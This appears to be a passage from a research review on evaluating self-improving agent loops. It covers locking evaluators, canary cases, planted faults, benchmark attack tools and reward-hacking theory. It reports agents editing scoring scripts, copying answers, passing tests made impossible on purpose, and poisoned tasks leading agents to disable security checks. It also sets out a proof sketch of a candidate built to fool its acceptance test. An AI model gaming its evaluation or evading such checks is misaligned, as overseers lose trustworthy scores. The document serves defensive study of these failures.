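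Even a real violation may not have changed a score. About 59% of the findings in HyperAgents concerned evaluation, but *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the evaluator, the task data and (in the main experiments) the rule for choosing parents among the parts the agent can't edit. According to documentation of the code on Mintlify, the system also removes any changes to the evaluation code before scoring. Some of the flagged edits may therefore have had no effect, and others probably changed code the agent had written to track its own performance. Edits to that tracking code could mislead later versions of the agent but couldn't directly raise the official score.

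The breakdown by function is uncertain. Luna found 74.9% of the planted bad edits and assigned the right function to roughly half of those (40.2% of all planted bad edits).

Flagged edits can also last a long time. In HyperAgents, the final best agent had inherited an average of 5.2 flagged edits from its ancestors, and in the DGM 3.5. Some had entered within the first ten iterations and remained 80 to 100 iterations later. False alarms also accumulate along a long ancestry, so these averages don't show how much real tampering survived. But selection by score doesn't weed out an edit unless it lowers the score. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a review of research on such systems, describes a more serious case, in which a few poisoned training tasks can lead an agent to write permanent rules that switch off security checks. The rules stay in force on later, clean tasks.

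### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) defines an independent evaluator as a set of tasks and a scoring criterion that the improvement procedure can't read, train on or modify. The ban on modification is the easiest of the three to enforce, because no one has to judge whether an edit was made honestly.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) provides the best controlled evidence for this. Two small language models tried to improve programs for assessing credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of film reviews. In some runs, the agents could edit the script that produced the score. In others, the system recorded whether the script had changed but took the score from a clean copy outside the workspace. Agents edited the script in about half of the runs. These edits always corrupted the result when the score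 came from the editable script, but never when it came from the clean copy.

The figure of one half is weak evidence about agents in general. Both models are far weaker than current ones, and any edit to the evaluation script counted as an attempt, whatever its purpose. Each condition also combined equal numbers of runs from two agent set-ups, so one set-up may have edited the script nearly every time and the other hardly ever. The effect of the lock is more convincing because it follows from how the lock works.

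When Atinafu and Cohen ran a scripted attack instead of an agent, the attack still read the test data in every run with a locked evaluator. Blocking access to the data stopped that but left the scoring script open to tampering, and only the two measures together stopped both. Locking the evaluator made the agents' runs 25% to 31% longer, though the full set of protections added only about 2% to runs in which the agent changed nothing. Even the larger slowdown seems acceptable when the alternative is scores nobody can trust.

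A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, is a simple way to detect changes. If one character changes, the hash almost certainly changes too. But a hash doesn't prevent changes, and it covers only the files chosen for hashing. A scoring script can stay the same while an edit alters a settings file or software library it uses, so those need hashes too. The loop must also be unable to replace the stored hashes.

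A list of permitted files is safer than a list of forbidden ones. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that writes checking programs for agent tasks. The system lets its improvement loop edit only certain instruction files and run settings, and rejects any edit that touches another file. The code that writes the checkers also has no link to the code that scores them, and receives no indication that correct labels exist. Checking edits against a list of permitted files needs no model and has no error rate to account for, so an auditor like Luna has to review only edits to those files.

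Computing the score outside the editable code doesn't protect it if that code supplies the inputs, as the DGM's missing markers show. Ning and colleagues faced this risk in one of their tasks, where a protected program read the benchmark score from the training log. They also checked the agents' edits for changes to that program or the evaluator. Where practical, it is safer for the outside program to calculate the score itself from the trained model or the raw answers.

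The specification needs the same protection. *L3M* (2026) describes a system for running agents that is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. An agent improving such a system could weaken the statement of a theorem or add a convenient assumption, and the proof would still pass. To prevent this, L3M keeps the specification and the evaluation criteria under a separate set of permissions and checks which assumptions each proof uses.

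### Separate roles and complete records

In a loop with separate roles, one component proposes an edit, a fixed program applies it, and another component grades the result. The proposer can't apply its own edits, so an edit to a protected file fails before it runs. The grader can't change the candidate or the acceptance rule. Wahi's loop had a similar structure, with fixed checks that could overrule the model judge. Liu and colleagues added an independent reviewer who checked each implementation before the tests began. They also ran every experiment from a fresh copy of the search code, kept the candidate and its evidence, and discarded any changes to the search code.

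Permissions have to enforce the division between proposer and grader, because giving the roles to separate agents isn't enough. A grader that can edit the candidate's code is not really separate from the proposer. Two agents that run on the same model may also make the same mistakes.

A loop's logs should be stored outside the sandbox. They should also be append-only, as *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* recommends, so that the system can add entries but nobody can rewrite old ones. A useful entry contains the exact edit, the parent version, the evaluator's version and the full results. *Self-Harness* (2026) adds the behaviour the edit is meant to change and the evidence that prompted it. This makes an audit easier, because a reviewer can compare the stated purpose with the code. For example, an edit described as a fix for slow file searches should not change how the harness counts failures.

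Complete records also let people undo a change. The DGM's archive links each version to its parent, so a person can trace a bad edit to the iteration that introduced it. The public records of ADAS don't contain enough information to reconstruct the ancestry, so nobody can tell from them which flagged edits its best agent inherited.

Deciding which version to restore can be hard. Suppose someone discovers in iteration 90 that an edit in iteration 8 inflated every later score. Going back to iteration 7 would throw away 82 iterations of work, some of it probably good. Before choosing, the developer can remove the edit from the latest version and score the result with a clean evaluator. If it still beats version 7 by a useful margin, most of the work is worth keeping. If it doesn't, the later choices probably depended on the inflated scores.

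### When a frozen evaluator goes stale

The main objection to freezing an evaluator is that it becomes less useful as the system changes. Candidates eventually pass nearly all the tests, and users start asking for things the tests don't cover. HyperAgents stopped improving within a few hundred iterations. Zhang and colleagues think this may be partly because the tasks and the evaluation never changed, and they recommend refreshing evaluations periodically.

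*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) adds a theoretical objection by proving that a proposer able to model its acceptance test can exploit it. Suppose the test is a program that always returns either accept or reject. The proposer can build a candidate that contains a copy of the test and runs it on the candidate's own code. The candidate behaves badly if the copy accepts it and well if the copy rejects it, so the test's verdict on this candidate is always wrong.

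A fixed test can still be useful, even though the theorem rules out a perfect one. Wrongly rejecting the candidate loses an improvement but does no damage. The proposer also has to know the test well enough to copy or predict it, which is harder if the loop never reveals its code. A hidden test becomes easier to predict if it stays the same for thousands of candidates, which is a good reason to replace it from time to time.

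Neither objection shows that the loop should make the replacement itself. HyperAgents includes a small test in which the agent could rewrite the rule for choosing which earlier version to build on. Its average score on two tasks was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for a rule written by people. With only five runs of each, none of the differences was statistically significant, so the experiment gives no good reason to let the agent rewrite the rule.

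A loop can adapt some of its checks while the final measurement stays fixed. In *Verify by Doing* (2026), the evaluator's working rubrics change along with the agent, but the task requirements, permissions and acceptance rules don't. The official rubrics are used only to score the finished output. A developer can test whether changing the working rubrics helps by comparing the loop with a version in which they are frozen. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of the evidence for self-improvement, cites such a comparison for a system called the Red Queen Gödel Machine.

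People can revise the fixed part between runs. The optimiser can report a suspected fault in a test but can't repair it. A person then stops the loop, examines the report, makes the change and gives the evaluator a new version number. It is best to decide in advance when to make revisions, for example after a set number of iterations or once 95% of candidates pass. A team that revises the evaluator whenever an attractive candidate fails will gradually fit it to the candidates the team already prefers.

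After the evaluator is revised, its new scores can't be compared with the old ones. Suppose the original system scored 80 and the current version 88, and the revised evaluator gives them 74 and 79. Comparing the new 79 with the old 80 would suggest that the system had got slightly worse, when it is five points better on the revised test. Both versions therefore need new scores before the loop restarts. Rescoring a sample of rejected candidates is also worthwhile, because the old evaluator may have scored a better candidate below the version that was kept.

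## How the evaluation infrastructure is itself tested

A team can test an evaluator much as a laboratory checks a balance with known weights, by giving it candidates whose correct scores the team already knows. Every new or revised version needs this testing. It makes sense to start with checks that take minutes, because if a scorer gives full marks to an empty file, there is little point in studying its finer errors.

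### Candidates with known scores

A positive control is a candidate that should pass. For each task, someone writes a reference solution, and the evaluator scores it like any other candidate. If the solution fails, either the task is impossible in that environment or the scoring is wrong. According to Anthropic, a task is also usually broken when a leading model fails it in all of 100 attempts.

A reference solution shows only that one correct answer passes, and many scoring faults reject correct answers that differ from the reference. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected value was 96.124991…. After Anthropic fixed such faults and used a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. A second person should therefore solve some of the tasks without seeing the reference solutions,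 and their correct answers should also pass.

A negative control is a candidate that should fail, and the simplest one does nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tried this on τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. An agent that returned empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on the language model GPT-4o passed 35%. In some tasks, the customer requests something the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the scorer counted an empty reply as a correct refusal. An improvement loop could therefore have raised the GPT-4o agent's score by making it return empty replies.

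Zhu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of validity in agent benchmarks. Outcome validity means that a passing score indicates a completed task. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Of ten popular agent benchmarks, seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven had flaws in task validity. On SWE-Lancer, one of the ten, an agent could score 100% without completing any tasks. By contrast, *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of tool-use tasks, reports that an agent passes none of its 397 validation tasks if it sends one uninformative reply and stops.

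Other worthless candidates are just as easy to make, such as one that gives the same answer to every case or one that lists every possible answer. The constant-answer control would have shown Wahi, before the optimiser found the same solution, that rating everything 3 beat the real judge.

### The unchanged system, run again

The next candidate is the current system with no changes. Running it several times shows how much the score varies by chance. Wahi reports that repeating an unchanged suite usually moved the result by at most one case. In the smallest suite, which had nine cases, one case was worth 11 points.

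The spread also shows whether the cases fail independently. If they do, and case *i* passes with probability *p*ᵢ, the variance of the number of passes is the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). Suppose 80 of 100 cases always pass and the other 20 each pass half the time. The average pass rate is 90%, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.25), or 2.2 points. No suite of 100 independent cases with that average can have a standard deviation above 3 points. If a team measures 5, something is making many cases fail together. Anthropic mentions leftover files and memory shortages as shared causes. Adding cases won't remove this kind of noise, because a server problem affects all of them.

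A team can test the whole loop with a placebo by replacing the optimiser's changes with meaningless ones, such as renamed variables, and letting the loop run as usual. Any progress the loop then records is false. ZayxShawn's tests in which no real improvement was available used the same principle.

### Planted faults

The controls show that an evaluator can distinguish a perfect candidate from an empty one, but most harmful changes are subtler. Mutation testing measures how many such changes a suite would detect. A team makes many copies of a working system, plants one small fault in each, and runs the suite on all of them.

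Suppose a team plants 100 faults in a customer-service agent and the suite detects 60. Reviewers examine the other 40 and find that 10 are harmless, for example because the fault deleted an instruction that another line repeats. The suite has caught 60 of the 90 real faults.

| Kind of fault | Real faults | Caught | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken tools and wrong hand-offs | 50 | 47 | 94% |
| Missing restrictions | 40 | 13 | 33% |
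| All | 90 | 60 | 67% |

The breakdown is more useful than the total because it shows that this team tests required behavior well and prohibited behavior poorly. The team can use the 27 missed restrictions as a list of tests to write.

Noise can make a suite seem to detect more faults than it does. As the arithmetic on regression suites showed, a gate that demands a perfect result on 50 cases can reject an unchanged agent in 39% of runs. It would also flag 39% of harmless edits. If *d* is the share of faults the suite actually detects, the alarm rate is *d* + 0.39(1 − *d*), so an alarm rate of 67% would mean that *d* is only about 45%. Repeated runs reduce this error.

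Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, applied mutation testing to ten systems in which several agents divide work and pass requests to one another. They planted 1,084 faults of 14 kinds, such as removing a hand-off or allowing an agent to use a forbidden tool. They ran each test three times and counted a fault as caught only if at least two runs differed from the original behaviour. The table shows results for three small suites.

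| Suite | Faults that changed how the agents coordinated (983) | Faults that let an agent make a forbidden tool call (177) |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's quick checks | 72% | 56% |
| One or two task tests per agent | 56% | 50% |
| A random tenth of all possible tests | 49% | 40% |

An agent that gains access to a forbidden tool can still finish its ordinary work, so tests of task success catch the fault only if the agent happens to use the tool. A full suite that also asked each agent to do things it must not do caught every fault counted. That perfect score is not meaningful on its own, because the count included only faults that the full suite could reveal.

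The hardest fault to detect was the removal of a restriction, which the small suites caught 19% to 28% of the time. In this set-up the tool stayed blocked even after the restriction was removed, so I would not read much into that figure without the permission results.

 The three small suites are also simplified stand-ins that the researchers designed, so they say little about any particular team's tests.

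Test suites from established open-source libraries vary widely in how many faults they catch. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reports that existing suites caught 58.6% of the faults planted in recently changed code in SciPy, 54.0% in Qiskit and 16.0% in pandas. It also reports that many regression tests written by language models enforced a fault already in the code. A team that has a model write tests from the current version should therefore check the expected results against the specification.

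Most of the human time goes into deciding which surviving mutants reveal real gaps in the test suite and which are harmless. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) automates part of this work by running the survivors against a much stronger suite. A mutant that fails there reveals a real gap in the original suite, but one that passes may still be a fault that both suites miss.

### Errors in the answers

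None of these checks reliably finds wrong labels, because a reference solution written to match a wrong label will pass. People have to review a sample of the labels. If they check 100 at random and find five wrong, the true error rate is probably between 2% and 11%. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect agent scores 95%, and an optimiser can gain the last five points only by learning the mistakes.

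Reviewers should decide on their own answer before they see the recorded label. They should also review cases the agent passed. Reviewing only failures will find labels that penalise a correct answer, but it will miss every case where the agent and the label make the same mistake.

Public benchmarks need this review as much as private suites. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) cites earlier work that found dozens of invalid tasks in τ-bench, which a new edition has since corrected. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Bianchi and colleagues had an agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. For each task, the agent read the instructions, the environment and the scoring, and cited the files that supported each finding. It reported a major fault in 25.7% of tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%.

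Major faults were least common in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%) and most common in medicine (41.5%) and safety (42.2%). Most faults in mathematics were unclear instructions. In safety, about half concerned the scoring, which often depends on model judges and rubrics.

The auditing agent also makes mistakes. Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 major findings, and 91% at least in part. The agent missed problems too, finding 14 of 21 that the maintainers of the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark had fixed independently. Adjusting the 25.7% figure for both error rates gives about 28% (25.7% × 0.73 ÷ 0.67), so the two kinds of error would nearly cancel. This is only a rough check, because the two rates come from different benchmarks and the agent could read records of past runs in the Terminal-Bench 2 comparison.

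Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. The owner of a loop should remove such tasks before the run rather than after a favoured candidate has failed.

### Canary cases

A canary case is one that no honest candidate can pass, so a pass signals a leak or cheating. Wahi discovered the idea by accident. One case in the 47-case contract suite required the agent to flag an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, which no sensible reading of the contract supports. An honest agent could therefore score at most 46, so the leak was evident when runs with access to old answer files scored 47.

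Wahi now plants such cases on purpose. They take little work to write, and they can reveal a leak nobody has thought of, because they depend on the result of the cheating rather than the method.

An agent that cheats only occasionally could still escape detection. If it copies answers on a random tenth of cases and works honestly on the rest, one canary has a 10% chance of catching it, and 20 canaries have an 88% chance. An agent that can recognise canaries will avoid all of them, and a canary that requires flagging a full stop is easy to recognise. A plausible wrong answer is harder to spot, but it is a suitable canary only if an honest agent is very unlikely to reach it by mistake.

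Canaries must also stay out of the score and the feedback. Otherwise the optimiser will try to make the agent pass a case that always fails, which in the contract suite would mean changing the agent so that it objects to full stops.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) produced canaries in bulk by altering the tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. The agents could see the tests but were told to follow the instructions, so a pass showed a willingness to cheat rather than a leak. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set based on software repairs but 2.9% of a similar set of short programming problems. Those rates describe models from 2025, but the method has two lasting uses.

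Canaries are tests altered so that an honest solution should fail them, and they need to be checked too. In one study, a language model wrote the altered tests. For the software repairs, the team ran each test on the original correct solution and on an empty one, both of which should fail. At least one of them passed in 8.8% of one type of test and 3.4% of the other. The team removed those tests because an honest solution could have passed them and been wrongly flagged. The team could not check the canaries for the short problems this way because those problems had no standard solutions to run.

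The passes are also known examples of cheating, so they can be used to test a monitor. Language-model monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on the short problems, but only 42% to 65% on the software repairs. A team that relies on a monitor can use the same method to measure how many cheats the monitor misses.

### Attacking the evaluator

An adversarial audit looks for ways to cheat before a candidate uses them, whereas canaries detect cheating once it happens. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to attack benchmarks. The agent maps how a benchmark runs and scores candidates, looks for places where the scorer relies on something a candidate controls, and then tries to maximize its score without doing the tasks. It must use the official test procedure and only the information and actions available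 to an ordinary candidate.

BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks and recorded 219 separate flaws. The table shows the number of benchmarks in which each class of flaw was a main route to the high score. Four benchmarks had two main routes.

| Class of flaw | Benchmarks, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The candidate and the scorer share an environment | 4 |
| The scorer trusts output that the candidate can alter | 4 |
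| The answers are within the candidate's reach | 2 |
| The scorer executes material that the candidate supplies | 2 |
| The scorer matches text too loosely | 1 |
| The scoring logic leaves gaps | 1 |
| The candidate's output can give instructions to a model judge | 0 |
| The candidate has more permissions than it needs | 0 |

The number of flaws is a poor guide to the danger. Most of the 219 flaws affected either a single task or the entire benchmark. Relatively few involved shared environments, but one of those could expose every task at once. Classes with no recorded flaws still matter, because excessive permissions can make another flaw easier to exploit.

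The team then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. Almost all the original attacks stopped working, but when BenchJack attacked again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. On those four, up to three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on two. The others mostly needed a redesign to separate the candidate from the scorer. A repaired evaluator needs a fresh attack, since repeating the old one only checks whether the patch blocks it. Even a result of zero means only that this attacker found no more exploits, and here the same product, Claude Code, did both the attacking and the repairing.

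A team can do a small version of this before an overnight run. The team gives the optimiser an hour in the sandbox to raise the score by any means except improving the system, then looks at what it did.

### Examining finished runs

BenchJack shows what a candidate could exploit, which may be very different from what candidates do. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackDetect, which examines runs after they finish. A model judge looks for evidence that the benchmark exposed a shortcut, that the agent used it, and that the score rose as a result. HackDetect therefore ignores a run in which the agent opened a hidden file but didn't use the contents in its submission, but flags an empty submission that receives full marks, even though the agent did nothing wrong.

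HackDetect's results across 2,385 runs varied widely among the 15 benchmarks. It flagged 331 of 494 successful runs (67.0%) on Frontier Science, a set of research questions, and 24 of 36 on AutoLab. The rate was at most 21.7% on every other benchmark, and zero on five. The Frontier Science agents had mostly found the paper behind a question and copied its solution. Looking up solutions may be legitimate, but the score then measures searching more than scientific reasoning.

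A benchmark's tasks can be easy to exploit even if agents don't often exploit them. On SWE-bench Verified, BenchJack could exploit nearly all the tasks, while HackDetect found a misleading score in 23 of 106 runs that had already been selected as suspicious. But over hundreds of attempts, an improvement loop can still find a flaw that few agents use in a single attempt.

Shao and colleagues measure score inflation as the score obtained through the shortcut minus the score without it. In the five cases where they had a fair comparison, the difference was between 0.45 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. These cases show how large the inflation can be, but they don't establish its average size.

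On 53 hand-labelled runs, HackDetect found 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine solutions (the other three runs fit neither group). So 94% of its alarms were right, but copying was very common in this sample. As with the auditors of harness edits, that share falls when cheating is rare. If 5% of runs involved copying and the error rates stayed the same, about 19% of alarms would be right. Twelve genuine solutions are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably, and on another benchmark HackDetect agreed with all 21 human labels. A team therefore needs to measure an auditor's false alarms on runs like its own.

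*Automating ML for Science* (2026) combines several of these checks in a study of agents that try to improve on published machine-learning results. Pilot runs exposed shortcuts, which the researchers closed. A separate agent now computes each score on hidden data with a standard evaluator. An auditing agent, which the researchers tested against human judgement, inspects every run for gaming.

### Reliability and validity

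An evaluator is reliable if it gives the same answer twice, and valid if it measures the right thing. Scoring legal advice by word count, for example, would be perfectly reliable but would reveal almost nothing about the advice's quality. But reliability limits validity. In classical test theory, a score's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its correlation with a repeat measurement. If two runs of a suite correlate at 0.49 across a set of candidates, the suite's scores can't correlate with real quality at more than 0.7.

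*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) compares benchmarks with intelligence tests. In both, people infer something broader from a score, and the inference holds only under certain conditions. For example, the test data must not have been used in training.

Repairing a test doesn't necessarily make it more valid. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) ran 23 models on four well-known tests of common sense and on revised versions meant to fix known faults. It also tested them on eight tasks that require common sense, such as working out what somebody falsely believes. Most revisions left the ranking of the models much as it was, and the revised tests predicted performance on the eight tasks no better than the originals. Both versions gave consistent predictions for only a few tasks. Some tasks had fewer than 100 examples, so small improvements could have gone unnoticed.

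Agreement between tests can also be misleading. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that some correlated more strongly with tests of a similar format than with tests of the same concept. Two multiple-choice tests may agree partly because both reward skill at multiple choice.

The decisive test of an improvement loop's evaluation is whether gains in the score predict gains on fresh tasks or in use. The test has to compare successive versions of the system, as in this invented example.

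| Version | Loop's score | Score on fresh tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 60 |
| After change 1 | 66 | 64 |
| After change 2 | 71 | 68 |
| After change 3 | 76 | 68 |
| After change 4 | 80 | 67 |

The two columns are highly correlated (0.86), but the evaluator was a good guide only at first. The first two changes raised the loop's score by 11 points and the fresh score by 8, while the last two raised the loop's score by 9 points and lowered the fresh score by 1. AIDE²'s later changes followed a similar pattern on most of its outside benchmarks.

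The fresh tasks should come from outside the loop's own collection, and where possible a different method should score them. If the same flawed judge grades both the loop's tasks and the fresh ones, the two scores will rise together. The team should also test some rejected candidates, because an evaluator can miss real gains. According to Anthropic, the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its tests used single, short attempts and didn't capture the model's improvement on longer tasks.

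### Where the checking can stop

Each of these checks depends on something that could also be wrong. A model judge decides what HackDetect flags, and people, who can make mistakes, label the runs used to test that judge. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* describes the same problem for benchmarks, since researchers can often compare a new benchmark only with older ones that nobody has validated.

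A test of a scorer needs little further checking when its result is easy to verify. If an empty file gets full marks, the scorer is wrong, and no expert has to confirm it. Even if BenchJack's attacking agent is unreliable, anyone can run the program it writes and see a high score for no work. This is a good reason to prefer checks that produce a demonstration over those that rely on opinion.

When a question comes down to opinion, such as whether a contract review is good, the best final check on the evaluator is evidence that people produced for other reasons. Wang and colleagues give the most weight to repairs that maintainers made without seeing the audit. A company can use customer complaints and corrected invoices in the same way. Such evidence also contains errors, but they are unlikely to be the same as the evaluator's.

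Another layer of checking is worthwhile only if it could change a decision. Suppose a person reviews 50 of an auditor's verdicts and agrees with 45. A second reviewer would probably change nothing if the loop edits a prompt that an engineer will read before release. But if the loop changes a system that makes payments, the five disagreements are worth examining before the run starts.

These checks need to be repeated. Shao and colleagues recommend a new audit after any change to the tasks, the agent, the harness or the scorer. Even if the evaluator hasn't changed, a stronger agent may find a shortcut that earlier ones missed. The controls take so little time that a team can run them before every loop. It can repeat the planted faults and the label review for each new version of the evaluator, and the attack whenever it gives the optimiser a new model.

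## The limits of optimising only what can be measured

An evaluator can pass all of these checks and still measure too little. Suppose a company runs an improvement loop on a customer-support agent and scores it by the share of tickets resolved, counting a ticket as resolved if the customer doesn't write back within three days. The scoring code may be repeatable, be out of the optimiser's reach and apply this rule correctly to every ticket, but it doesn't measure whether the customer's problem was solved.

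### The argument, premise by premise

The worry that such a loop will damage whatever its score leaves out rests on four premises:

1. The loop selects candidates only by their score.
2. The score omits something that people value.
3. Some changes that raise the score reduce the omitted thing.
4. The search is strong enough to find those changes.

Omitting something from the score doesn't necessarily make it decline, though that is the usual conclusion. A change that harms it must also score higher than the harmless changes available at the time. The harmful change does so in this invented example, which counts tickets out of 1,000.

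| Version of the agent | Marked as resolved | Problems really fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 700 | 650 |
| Searches the help pages better | 730 | 680 |
| Closes a ticket after one unanswered message | 790 | 620 |

The loop keeps the version that closes tickets early. If that version had scored 720, the loop would have kept the better search instead, and customers would have benefited.

A simple loop such as autoresearch selects changes only by score. A regression suite or a hard gate adds other conditions, but anything those conditions don't cover is no better protected than before. The results also depend on the optimiser, which generates the proposals that the score is used to select from. A language model asked to improve a support agent will probably propose many of the things a competent support manager would.

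The score omits some of what matters. Asking customers whether their problem was solved would give the company a better score, but it would still miss customers who believed a confident wrong answer. Other outcomes, such as whether a customer renews a contract next year, can be measured, but too late for a loop that needs a score within ten minutes.

A change can raise the score by making answers more correct, which also helps the customer, or by closing cases early, which does not. Most of the disagreement is about how common the second kind of change is, and that probably changes during a run as the easy improvements run out.

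The strength of the search depends on how capable the optimiser is as well as on the number of candidates. Closing tickets sooner takes a one-line edit, so a run of 20 candidates could easily produce it. Wording replies so that dissatisfied customers feel awkward about writing back is subtler, and finding it might take thousands of candidates or a very capable optimiser.

So for an ordinary loop the conclusion is a matter of probability. Three formal results describe conditions under which something stronger holds.

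### What the formal results assume

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in employment contracts, where a worker divides effort between several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. In the simplest version there are two tasks, and the worker finds an hour on either equally hard. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, then gives the worker a reason to spend every hour on it. Weaker incentives can produce better work overall, because a worker on a fixed wage has no reason to prefer either task and will divide a normal day's effort as the employer asks.

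The result assumes that the tasks compete for the same effort and that the worker will do a reasonable day's work without a bonus. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) likens AI designers to people who write contracts, because both have to translate a goal into something they can implement. A support agent doesn't get tired, but its qualities compete for space in the prompt, for tokens and for the customer's patience. The closest equivalent to a fixed wage is to leave the agent as it is and rely on the habits its model already has, which may be good enough for politeness.

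*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the proxy that an optimiser maximises. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources prevent the optimiser from increasing them all at once. The paper's first theorem shows that if the search converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a measured attribute, which would raise the proxy further.

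Their example is a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The figures below are calculated from this setup, assuming that the two measured attributes stay equal to each other, that the two omitted ones stay equal to each other, and that none can fall below zero.

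| Revenue + engagement (the proxy) | Diversity + well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 8.0 | 11.7 | 19.7 |
| 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 12.0 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 14.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 14.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because the system starts with little revenue and plenty of diversity. Past the halfway point, the loss of diversity outweighs each extra unit of revenue, but the proxy keeps rising through the last row of the table.

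Here the damage stops at 14.1 because the omitted attributes can't go below zero. The second theorem gives conditions under which the damage has no limit. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Under these conditions, complete optimisation of any incomplete proxy eventually takes total value below any given level, whichever attributes the designer chose to include. The theorem applies only to a search that pushes the proxy to its limit, which a run of 100 edits to a prompt does not do.

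In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) looked for a guarantee that holds however far the search goes. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. A proxy is hackable if one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true goal. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy score can never lower the true score.

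They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, since it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe, even though it leaves out the kitchen, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on it while being worth less to the owner.

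The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Compare a robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing with one that always cleans only the kitchen. The first averages 0.5 on the proxy and the second scores 0, but their values to the owner are 0.5 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every random policy is allowed, a proxy is safe only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true goal does, or if one of the two ranks them all as equal.

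A loop tests a finite number of candidates, and the paper proves that useful safe proxies always exist for finite sets. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from that theorem, but the condition excludes only a degenerate case.) However, to be sure of having found such a proxy, a developer would have to know every candidate the optimiser will propose and how good each one is, which would make the proxy unnecessary.

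The definition is also very strict, since a single bad pair among billions makes a proxy hackable even if no search would come near it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that a test passed only by proxies equivalent to the true reward is too restrictive to be useful, and Skalse and colleagues themselves call their definitions conservative. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how likely a particular loop is to go wrong.

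### How much search a proxy can bear

The standard measurement of this effect comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The experiment required knowing the true quality of a huge number of answers. Human graders would have been too expensive, so the researchers used one large reward model in their place. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the large model's score.

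One of their methods was best-of-*n* selection, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The true reward followed

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The constant *α* sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and *β* sets how quickly the proxy's errors offset that rise. The true reward peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting value of zero at *d* = *α*/*β*. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.1, it peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5 and is back to zero when *d* = 10.

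These distances are much larger than they look, because *d*² = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The table shows the true reward for that proxy and an invented, worse one.

| Answers to choose from | *d* | True reward, *β* = 0.1 | True reward, *β* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.04 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.54 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.84 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 2.16 | 0.66 |
| 200 billion | 5.0 | 2.50 | −1.25 |

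With *β* = 0.1, a developer would need about 200 billion answers to reach the peak, so best-of-*n* selection would never reach it in practice. With *β* = 0.25, the developer would need about 150. Gao and colleagues tested the formula up to 60,000 answers.

This curve doesn't directly give the stopping point for an improvement loop, because its formula describes independent answers from one fixed model, while a loop builds each candidate on the last. For reinforcement learning, which also builds on its own earlier steps, the same team found a different formula, *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*), and warned against using *d* to compare methods.

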